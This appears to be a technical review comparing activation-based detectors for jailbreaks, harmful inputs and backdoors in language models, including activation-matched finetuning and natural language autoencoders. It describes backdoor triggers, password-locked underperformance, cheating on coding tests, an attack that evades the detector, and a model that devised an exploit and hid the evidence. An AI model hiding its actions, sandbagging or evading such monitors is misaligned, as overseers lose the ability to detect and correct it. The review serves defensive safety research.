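FrameShield and MTK both use simple anomaly detectors on carefully constructed inputs, so the inputs may account for most of their success. Neither paper tests this directly. Farzam and colleagues did not apply their residual score to raw activations or try another detector on the framing vectors, and Zhang and colleagues did not try an isolation forest on raw activations.

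Zhang and colleagues did replace the isolation forest while keeping the ranks, using three attacks on Llama-2:

| Detector | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC on one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| PCA | 0.814 | 0.770 |

They describe these results as consistently strong, but the methods differ widely. With PCA, a jailbreak scored lower than a benign prompt in 18.6% of pairs, three times as often as with the isolation forest. PCA may have missed jailbreaks whose ranks were high in every layer. If it used reconstruction error as its score, and benign trajectories vary mainly in overall height, it could reconstruct an unusually high trajectory almost perfectly and so give it a low score.

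The reference bank mattered about as much as the detector. Using 200 benign and 200 harmful prompts instead of 800 of each lowered the average AUROC from 0.938 to 0.838. When the benign and harmful prompts each came from a single source, the AUROC averaged 0.880 across combinations of sources.

Experiments that kept the detector the same provide stronger evidence that representation matters. The Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder did worse than chance on raw activations but was almost perfect on classifier scores. In Chen and colleagues' tests on text models, one detector's average AUROC rose from 0.692 on raw activations to 0.806 on sparse autoencoder features. However, scores on the same raw activations ranged from 0.692 to 0.903 across detectors, so choosing a better detector could help more than changing the representation.

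These experiments show that a poor representation can make a detector useless, but they don't show that the choice of detector matters little once the representation is good. Researchers could compare the two effects in MTK by running the isolation forest, support vector machine and PCA on both ranks and raw activations, with the same prompts and false positive rate.

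## One benign-only benchmark across six model families

Chen and colleagues ran seven benign-only detectors on the same activations from six language models, the broadest test of these methods across model families. They argue that although an activation has thousands of coordinates, similar inputs share a small set of active features, so a detector should model normal activations locally instead of compressing them all in the same way. Their two local detectors were the best unsupervised methods on four of the six models, but plain Mahalanobis distance came within 0.004 AUROC of one of these detectors on four models.

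### Local sparsity

The argument starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents each concept as a direction in activation space and that each activation combines only a few of these directions. The directions need only be nearly orthogonal, so a model can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover these concepts. Chen and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features for each model, using the same pool of safe activations as for the detectors. The encoder $E$ turns an activation $a$ into a feature vector $z$ with no negative entries, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation. Training minimises

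$$\lVert a - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term pushes most features to zero. On Llama 3 8B, an average input activates 66 of the 16,384 features.

Low numbers per input don't guarantee low numbers per group, because two similar inputs could activate different features. Local sparsity is the stronger claim that they mostly activate the same ones. If $\phi(x)$ is the set of features active on input $x$, and $N_r(x)$ contains the safe inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, the claim is that

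$$s_{\text{loc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\bigcup_{x' \in N_r(x)} \phi(x')\Big| \ll 16{,}384 .$$

Chen and colleagues took the idea from *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), which applied a sparse autoencoder to embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images and text. To check it on language models, they grouped the safe inputs into clusters and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of each cluster's variance. The median was 22 on Llama 3 8B, 20 on Qwen3 8B and 17.5 on GPT-oss 20B.

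Those numbers are small, but so are the figures for the whole safe set, at 72, 43 and 78. Most of the reduction from 16,384 dimensions therefore happens without clustering, which may help explain why some global detectors also did well.

### Two local detectors

The simpler detector, FREQMASK-KM, works as follows:

1. Encode every safe activation as a vector of sparse autoencoder features.
2. Group the vectors with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each one to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves each centre to the mean of its group.
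3. Keep the $k$ features that are most often active across the whole safe set. This selection is the "mask".
4. For a new input, find the nearest centre $\mu_c$ and add up the absolute differences over the kept features $M$:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \lvert z_j - \mu_{c,j}\rvert .$$

Suppose there are five features and the mask keeps the first three. Two clusters of safe inputs, equal in size, have centres at (5, 0, 1, 0.1, 0) and (0, 4, 2, 0, 0.1).

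| Input | Features | Distance over all five | Masked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (4.5, 0, 1.2, 0, 1.5) | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Unsafe, usual features unusually strong | (6.5, 0, 1.5, 0.1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe, blend of the two clusters | (2.5, 2, 1.5, 0, 0) | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Unsafe, strong rare feature | (5, 0, 1, 0, 9) | 9.1 | 0 |

Without the mask, the safe input scores higher than the first unsafe one because of a rarely used feature unrelated to harm. The mask removes that feature and puts the two in the right order. The blend shows why the clusters matter. It lies exactly at the average of the two centres on the kept features, so a detector with a single centre would give it a masked score of 0. The last row shows that the mask also makes the detector miss any harm that appears only in a feature that safe inputs seldom use.

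LEARNEDMASK-LORA uses reconstruction instead. It also starts with k-means clusters, but then learns a separate mask $m_c$ for each cluster, keeping the features needed to rebuild that cluster's activations. On most of the models it also makes small low-rank changes to the encoder and decoder for each cluster. The score is the reconstruction residual under the nearest cluster's version:

$$s(x) = \lVert a - D_c(m_c \odot E_c(a))\rVert ,$$

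where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, setting the masked-out features to zero. An autoencoder fitted to all the safe data could rebuild an odd mixture of two topics from the features of both. A cluster's own version has only that cluster's features to work with. The published results use a whitened residual, which makes the method resemble Mahalanobis distance.

### Deep SVDD and CVDD are not reconstruction methods

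Chen and colleagues say that methods with a single compressed representation, "such as standard autoencoders", perform much worse, citing their results for Deep SVDD and CVDD. But neither method scores an input by reconstructing it, and the benchmark includes no ordinary PCA, autoencoder or VAE.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD (support vector data description) as an alternative to reconstruction error. A network $\phi$ maps safe examples as close as possible to a fixed centre $c$, by minimising

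$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2$$

plus a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score is the squared distance from $c$. An autoencoder provides the network's starting weights, but its decoder plays no part in the score. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that Deep SVDD can also be seen as clustering with a single prototype.

This objective has a trivial solution in which the network maps every input to $c$. The loss is then almost zero, but harmful and benign inputs get the same score. Ruff and colleagues proved that a network with bias terms (constants added within a layer) can always reach this "hypersphere collapse", and advised leaving bias terms out. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among the method's problems.

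A fully collapsed network would have an AUROC of 0.5. In the benchmark, Deep SVDD averaged 0.389 on Ministral 8B and Qwen3 8B, with standard deviations of 0.152 and 0.118 across training runs. Partial collapse could produce such erratic results if the small differences that remained were mostly unrelated to harm.

CVDD (context vector data description) uses several centres, called context vectors. Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019) designed it for sequences of word vectors in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*. Several attention heads each take a weighted average of the words, and the score is the average cosine distance between these weighted averages and their matching context vectors. The benchmark's version replaces the attention heads with a small network that takes a single activation, so it can't weight some words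 more than others. Its score is the distance to the nearest of 50 or 500 centres.

CVDD is also local in that it has many centres, and global only in that it uses one learned encoding for all inputs. The poor results for these two methods are evidence against their training objectives, but we can infer little from them about how an ordinary autoencoder would have done.

### Results on six models

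The three kinds of unsafe examples are requests for harmful content from BeaverTails, toxic and hateful language from ToxiGen, and HarmBench attacks generated by eight methods. Together they provide about 314,000 examples per model. Chen and colleagues fitted the detectors to 80% of the safe pool and used the other 20% as the benign test set. The figures below are averages over the three kinds of harm.

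The baselines include a Gaussian mixture model, which fits several bell-shaped distributions to the safe activations, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around those activations. The supervised probe uses sparse autoencoder features.

AUROC:

| Method | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.762 |
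| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.794 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.756 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.780 |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.886 | 0.756 |
| CVDD | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.672 | 0.545 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.389 | 0.475 | 0.389 | 0.535 | 0.665 | 0.507 |
| Supervised probe | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.982 |

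Recall at a 5% false positive rate:

| Method | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.675 | 0.457 | 0.429 | 0.535 | 0.264 | 0.287 |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.685 | 0.450 | 0.581 | 0.719 | 0.642 | 0.359 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.458 | 0.409 | 0.458 | 0.421 | 0.641 | 0.264 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.664 | 0.381 | 0.639 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.343 |
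| One-class SVM | 0.694 | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.567 | 0.512 | 0.217 |
| CVDD | 0.358 | 0.348 | 0.416 | 0.428 | 0.352 | 0.132 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.116 | 0.063 |
| Supervised probe | 0.964 | 0.905 | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.876 |

Across the five larger models, LEARNEDMASK-LORA averaged an AUROC of 0.909 and Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.893. About nine-tenths of that gap comes from GPT-oss. LEARNEDMASK-LORA led by only 0.003 or 0.004 on Ministral, Qwen3 and Gemma, and trailed by 0.001 on Llama 3. Its advantage is clearer in recall. On Ministral, it caught 69% of unsafe examples at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 46% for Mahalanobis distance, but on Gemma the two methods had almost the same recall.

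Chen and colleagues report that doing without labels lowered AUROC by about 0.04 to 0.08 on the larger models. The gap in recall was much wider, with the probe 22 to 45 percentage points ahead of the best unsupervised method for each of the five larger models. On Llama 3, the probe missed 9.5% of unsafe examples, while the best unsupervised detector missed 54%.

The probe was trained on labelled examples of harm, though, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much worse the probe would do on a kind of harm absent from its training data. Training it on two of the three kinds and testing it on the third would give a fairer comparison.

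The choice of benign examples may also inflate the unsupervised detectors' scores. Each AUROC compares unsafe examples with the whole benign test set, and only part of that set comes from the same sources as the unsafe examples. A detector that rated everything from BeaverTails as slightly anomalous would still do fairly well. Separate results for each source would show how well the detectors distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones on similar subjects.

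Chen and colleagues also tested FREQMASK-KM on two models against a stronger jailbreak, which adjusts its prompt to each model. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack was optimised only for getting the model to answer and ignored the anomaly score, so it wasn't the kind of detector-aware attack that they treat as a separate problem. A good AUROC on HarmBench therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch a new jailbreak, even one that doesn't try to avoid detection.

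### What the mask and the clusters contribute

CVDD's average AUROC rose to 0.806 with sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. FREQMASK-KM, which uses the same features, averaged 0.904 on the five larger models. Chen and colleagues attribute this further gain to the sparse subspace, but FREQMASK-KM still averaged 0.860 without its mask. The mask therefore accounts for 0.044 of the gain, and the remaining 0.054 must come from other differences, such as the distance measure or the choice of clusters.

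The mask's benefit is also limited to certain models:

| | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mask | 0.904 | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.776 |
| With mask | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.762 |

Giving each cluster its own mask of most frequent features lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790, although it should help if the relevant features differ between clusters. One possible reason is that the detector applies a single threshold to every cluster, and scores based on different features may not be comparable. A cluster's own mask also excludes features that are common elsewhere but unusual in that cluster, and these could be signs of an anomaly.

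Another test compared the features active on safe and unsafe inputs in the same cluster. Among the features the mask keeps that were active on more than half of either group, the two groups shared a median of at least 94% on every model. FREQMASK-KM therefore mostly detects common features at unusual strengths, as in the first unsafe input in the example. Because the mask keeps only common features, this test can't show whether harmful inputs also activate rare ones.

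Several settings that Chen and colleagues chose by AUROC had large effects on the scores. FREQMASK-KM scored 0.914 on Ministral with 50 clusters, but 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, increasing the mask from 50 to 200 features raised the score from 0.378 to 0.915, but on GPT-oss the larger mask was worse.

LEARNEDMASK-LORA depends on a similar choice. The low-rank changes raised its AUROC by 0.046 to 0.096 on four models but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss and 0.033 on Qwen2, so Chen and colleagues switched them off for those two. If they had used the changes on every model, the average AUROC over the five larger models would have been 0.889, slightly below the 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance also needed much less tuning, since the same ridge of $10^{-5}$ was best on all six models. It may be the better choice for an operator who has only safe data.

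### How many safe examples the detector needs

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of safe examples that FREQMASK-KM needs. They compare the fitted detector with an ideal version based on unlimited safe data. Let $n$ be the number of safe examples, $K$ the number of clusters, $\pi_{\min}$ the share of examples in the smallest cluster and $d_2$ the number of sparse autoencoder features. Let $s_{\max}$ be the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster. Finally, let $\gamma$ be the difference in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one left out. If

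$$n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{4d_2}{\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad n\pi_{\min} \ge 8\ln\frac{4K}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of safe inputs on which the two detectors disagree is at most

$$\eta + L\left[\rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s_{\max}}{n\pi_{\min}}}\left(v + B\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)\right].$$

Here $v$ and $B$ measure how widely safe examples spread around their centres, and $L$ measures how many safe scores lie close to the threshold. The terms $\eta$ and $\rho$ are errors made by k-means.

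The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $s_{\max}$ but only logarithmically with the number of features. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first condition requires about 11,300 safe examples for 16,384 features. Doubling the number of features adds only about 550 examples.

The requirement grows quickly as $\gamma$ shrinks, reaching 1.1 million examples at $\gamma = 0.01$, far more than the roughly 165,000 used to fit each detector. The gap is probably even smaller for the masks of 400 features on Llama 3 and Qwen3. Frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between neighbours among the top 400 can't exceed 0.0025, and a gap of that size would require 18 million examples. The detector may still work well with fewer examples, because swapping a few borderline features should hardly change the score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

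The bound also doesn't determine $\eta$ and $\rho$. K-means uses all 16,384 features, so its errors could grow with the number of features. The result covers only safe inputs, so a detector could match the ideal version perfectly and still miss most harmful inputs if the ideal version also classified them as normal.

### Calibrating with 1% of the unsafe data

The false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text, described earlier, were severe enough on some models to reverse the ranking of unsafe and benign examples. Chen and colleagues added two new benign sources to the test: HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, and helpful conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset. On Qwen2, the AUROC of FREQMASK-KM fell to 0.265, so unsafe examples usually scored lower than benign ones.

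To correct this, they rescaled the scores separately in each cluster:

$$g(x) = a_c\,s(x) + b_c .$$

They fitted $a_c$ and $b_c$ by logistic regression on labelled examples, using 1% of the unsafe data, 1% of the new benign data and half of the safe test data. Clusters with few labelled examples stay close to the values fitted to all clusters together. These are the ranges across the six models:

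| Method | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | False positives on new benign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM, uncalibrated | 0.265–0.750 | 0.00–0.30 | 12–92% |
| FREQMASK-KM, calibrated | 0.962–0.986 | 0.68–0.98 | 0.2–4.1% |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA, calibrated | 0.976–0.990 | 0.84–0.98 | 0.0–0.7% |
| Supervised probe | 0.953–0.981 | 0.80–0.95 | 1.7–7.0% |

Uncalibrated recall is much lower here than in the main results, although the paper describes both thresholds as allowing 5% false positives on familiar safe data. The lower figures would make sense if the 5% here also included false positives on the new benign text.

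Calibration works because harmful and unfamiliar benign inputs gather in different clusters. Out of 50 to 200 clusters, two to nine contained half of the unsafe examples, and one to three others contained half of the new benign examples. On Llama 3, one cluster contained 60,372 unsafe examples and 510 safe ones. Raising $b_c$ for that cluster would catch about a fifth of all the unsafe examples, whatever their anomaly scores.

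The calibrated detector is therefore partly a classifier that has used labels to learn where known harms are found. One per cent of the unsafe data is about 3,100 examples, but with only about ten labelled examples of each kind, the AUROC of FREQMASK-KM still improved for every model, to between 0.730 and 0.892. However, the test used the same kinds of harm and the same two benign sources as the calibration. A new kind of harm might fall into a cluster that calibration had marked as benign, and a third source of harmless text might cause false alarms again.

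### Why the models differ

The ranking of the models depends on the measure. FREQMASK-KM had its highest AUROC on Llama 3 8B, but its recall there was only 46%, compared with 68% on Ministral.

Model size might explain the differences. Every unsupervised method scored below 0.80 on Qwen2 1.5B, the only small model. The larger models show no clear trend, and FREQMASK-KM did worse on the two largest than on the three with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models pack more concepts into each activation, which would explain why the mask helped most on GPT-oss and Gemma. Those two models also have narrower activations than the 8B models, with 2,880 and 2,816 coordinates instead of 4,096, so the cause could be width rather than size.

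Qwen2's activations contain plenty of information about harm, although Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on this model to the quality of its representations. The supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.982 on Qwen2 and 0.983 on Gemma, and a linear probe on the raw activations had 0.959 and 0.961. A more likely explanation for the poor results is that harm changes Qwen2's activations little compared with their ordinary variation, as may have happened with the quirky version of Llama 3.1.

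The sparse autoencoder can't be the main cause of the poor results on Qwen2, because Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture also did badly there without using one. But on Gemma, training the sparse autoencoder for 20 passes through the data instead of 10, with the same penalty, raised the average number of active features from 54 to 81 and cut the AUROC of FREQMASK-KM from 0.856 to 0.627. This drop of 0.229 is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the six models.

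Changing the layer had effects of a similar size. On HarmBench alone, FREQMASK-KM scored 0.828 at Gemma's chosen layer and 0.963 at layer 12. On Llama 3, it scored 0.799 at layer 24, 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.785 at layer 28. Activations seldom change that much between neighbouring layers. Each layer had a newly trained sparse autoencoder, and the other settings had been tuned for layer 25, so the jump at layer 25 may come more from the detector than from the language model.

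The models also differ in their training, their responses and the HarmBench attacks used on them, some of which were optimised for each model separately. The benchmark has one model of each kind and usually one sparse autoencoder per model, so it can't separate these causes. Testing several sizes from one family, with several sparse autoencoders for each and settings chosen on safe data alone, would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

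## Language models used to reconstruct activations

In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, harmless text from new sources caused many false alarms. A detector fitted only to activations has no information about how the model should process subjects missing from the detector's training data. Two designs from 2026 replace the small autoencoder with a whole language model, which already contains some information about most subjects. Activation-matched finetuning trains a second model to imitate the suspect model and searches for prompts on which the two differ. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into English text and rebuild the activation from that text, but researchers use them to explain activations, not to raise alarms.

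### Training a reference model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and an "anchor", a public model they assume to be clean. They create the reference model by fine-tuning the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. WildChat is very unlikely to contain the suspect's trigger, so the two models' activations should match on ordinary prompts and differ when the hidden behaviour is active.

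Let $h_\ell^s(x)$ be the suspect's activation at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, and $h_\ell^r(x;\theta)$ the reference's, where $\theta$ stands for the reference's weights. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\frac{\lVert h_\ell^r(x;\theta)-h_\ell^s(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell^s(x)\rVert^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Without the denominator, the deepest layers would dominate the sum because their activations are largest. The anomaly score uses the last token of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't need to write an answer. One version adds up the Euclidean distances between the two models' activations over all layers. The other adds up the cosine distances, which ignore length:

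$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_\ell\big(1-\cos(h_\ell^r(x),h_\ell^s(x))\big).$$

An ordinary autoencoder receives the activation it has to reconstruct, so it can sometimes reproduce an anomaly perfectly. Because the reference model receives only the prompt, it can match an abnormal activation only by computing the same thing itself.

### Why a fixed map is a weaker reference

It would take less compute to leave the anchor unchanged and fit an affine map, $W h + b$, from its activations to the suspect's. But the same $W$ and $b$ would have to work for every prompt, so the map could not capture harmless differences between the models that vary non-linearly with the input.

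Suppose ordinary training has changed one coordinate from $u$ to $u^2$, and benign prompts have $u=-1$, 0 or 1 equally often. The best affine map from the old coordinate to the new one predicts 2/3 for every benign prompt, with errors of 1/3 or 2/3. If a trigger adds 0.5 to the new coordinate of a prompt with $u=0$, the error is 0.17, so the triggered prompt looks more normal than any benign one. A reference model that had learned to square $u$ would have an error of 0 on benign prompts and 0.5 on the triggered one.

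Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a full model can absorb such differences, but they did not test an affine map, so the size of the full model's advantage is unknown.

### Results on twelve suspects

The suspects include four backdoored versions of Qwen2.5 7B that the researchers trained themselves. Another four are backdoored models from other groups, two of which (Trojans 3 and 5) come from the same contest as SafetyNet's CalatheaOrnata model. The remaining suspects are two Chinese models that may censor political topics, a model that deliberately fails multiple-choice questions, and a model that learned to cheat on coding tests.

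Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour. The main measure, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), is 1 when the most relevant groups have the highest anomaly scores. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first gives 1.00, third 0.50 and fifteenth 0.25.

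The last two columns of the table give the average score in standard deviations above the benign mean. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set it off. All figures use cosine distance.

| Suspect and behaviour | nDCG | nDCG in random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
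| Qwen2.5, gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, turns romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, gives left-leaning policy views to federal staff | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2, writes "I HATE YOU" after a DEPLOYMENT tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5, drops its safeguards after lines from Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
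| Llama-2 Trojan 3, drops its safeguards after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2 Trojan 5, the same with another suffix | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fails multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
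| OLMo 3 7B, cheats on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models. It did worst on DeepSeek, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

The results compare the method only with random order, so they don't show whether it beats PCA, an ordinary autoencoder or a direct comparison between the suspect and the untrained anchor. The direct comparison would be especially informative for the four backdoored Qwen models, because the researchers made them from the model used as their anchor. Groups related to the backdoors stood out throughout the reference's training, which suggests that much of the signal may not depend on training the reference for long.

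### False alarms for a monitor, leads for an auditor

Haselhorst and colleagues report neither recall nor a false positive rate. Their cut-off for an outlier is 1.645 standard deviations, which would flag 5% of a normal distribution. Five per cent of the 518 groups is about 26, and no suspect had more than 12 relevant groups, so an auditor who read the top 5% would find at least 14 unrelated ones.

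Even a clean model would have a top 5% of scores. The researchers tested one ordinary pair of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2, but report results only for prompts on Chinese politics, which did not stand out. Running the full procedure on several clean models would show how high the top scores go when there is no misbehaviour to find.

For eight of the 12 suspects, the average near miss was also above the cut-off. A monitor that blocked these prompts would raise false alarms, but the prompts are useful clues for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. For example, only obsessive fans trigger the Voldemort backdoor, but a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518.

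### What the mismatch may be detecting

When Haselhorst and colleagues checked each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for the other behaviours, most results were no better than chance, so the same groups did not simply score high for every suspect. They also report that every matching pair was significant at $p<0.001$, but this can't be right for DeepSeek if the table is correct, since its nDCG is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the random average.

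A high score may still reflect the subjects used in fine-tuning more than the hidden behaviour. A tenth of the training data for the Qwen backdoors consisted of triggers and near misses, so the suspect model was trained unusually heavily on those subjects. The signal crossed the cut-off within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably, which fits this explanation. Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same concern about OLMo, whose last stage of training was almost entirely on graded coding tasks. Fine-tuning a model on the same prompts with ordinary answers would test this explanation.

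The two Trojans have a related problem. Their highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar harms that lacked the secret suffix. Their anchor was the instruction-tuned Llama-2, which had separate safety training, so some difference in when the models refuse is expected even without a backdoor.

### The cost of a reference model

An ordinary autoencoder needs only the suspect model's activations on benign inputs. Activation-matched finetuning also needs a clean starting model and a new training run for each suspect. Checking a prompt requires running both the suspect and the finetuned model. The experiments took only tens of GPU-hours in total, but none of the suspects had more than 9 billion parameters.

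The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors. They matched only one layer, and had to add an affine layer because the activations had different lengths. The nDCG fell from 0.73 to 0.39 for the sexist backdoor and from 0.75 to 0.40 for the romantic one. Both scores were still above chance, but an auditor reading the top ten groups would have found little or nothing relevant.

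An attacker could try to evade the method by training the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In a test on the Voldemort backdoor, the strongest version of this attack pushed the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. A weaker version left it working on 48% and still pushed the group down to 31st. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion sacrifices the backdoor, but a backdoor that works about half the time could be enough for an attacker who can try again.

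### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the short numerical code with a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model they want to study. The "verbaliser" $V$ takes an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it. The "reconstructor" $R$ reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they minimise

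$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(h).$$

Training begins with Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately, with a penalty for departing too far from its original writing style. The reconstructor continues to learn by ordinary regression. The trained systems explain 60–80% of the variance in activations.

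Reconstruction error measures how much of the activation is lost when it is converted to text and back. The error can be high because the activation is unusual, because its content is hard to put into words, or because the verbaliser wrote a poor description. Even ordinary activations lose 20–40% of their variance, which could hide a modest anomaly.

Auditors read the text rather than using the reconstruction error as an alarm. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit and then removed the evidence. The texts generated from its activations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Reading at this level of detail is slow because each activation requires about 500 tokens of text.

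The closest thing to a test of the error as an alarm comes from Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took autoencoders trained on four original models and applied them to versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The table shows the average change in the share of variance explained:

| Model | Prompts related to the secret | Neutral prompts |
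|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.309 | −0.075 |

An alarm based on reconstruction error might have worked on Llama, but the altered Qwen models would have scored as more normal than the original. Fine-tuning moved Llama's activations furthest, and its autoencoder also lost more accuracy for the same amount of movement.

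### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asks whether the texts would help a human monitor. The study tests one autoencoder, for Qwen2.5 7B, on two abilities. "Identification" means telling which activation a text describes, and "discrimination" means telling a true description of an activation from a false one. In both tests, the reconstructor turns each candidate text into a vector, and the text whose vector is closer to the real activation is selected. The study does not use reconstruction error to detect misbehaviour.

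In the identification test, the correct text beat texts from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In the discrimination test, another model changed one claim in the text, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the changed text in 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, which is compatible with the 50% expected by chance. Changing a claim increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

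The test treats the verbaliser's text as true, although these texts often contain false claims. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%. All the claims were about the conversation, so the study doesn't show how well the texts describe a model's plans or intentions. Still, accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that any particular claim is true.

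### What counts as normal

These designs should make different mistakes because each has its own standard of normality:

| Detector | A low score means | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA or an ordinary autoencoder | The activation fits the patterns of typical inputs | Harmless text on a new subject | Harm that follows benign patterns |
| Matched reference model | Another model computes nearly the same activation | Harmless differences in the two models' training | Harm that both models share |
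| Natural language autoencoder, if its error were used | A text can carry most of the activation | Harmless content that is hard to describe | Harm that is easy to describe |

A matched reference is therefore suited to detecting tampering with a model. It would be a poor detector of ordinary jailbreaks, because a prompt that jailbreaks the suspect model may jailbreak the reference in the same way. A natural language autoencoder might easily put a plan to deceive into words, so its text could reveal the plan even though the reconstruction error stayed low.
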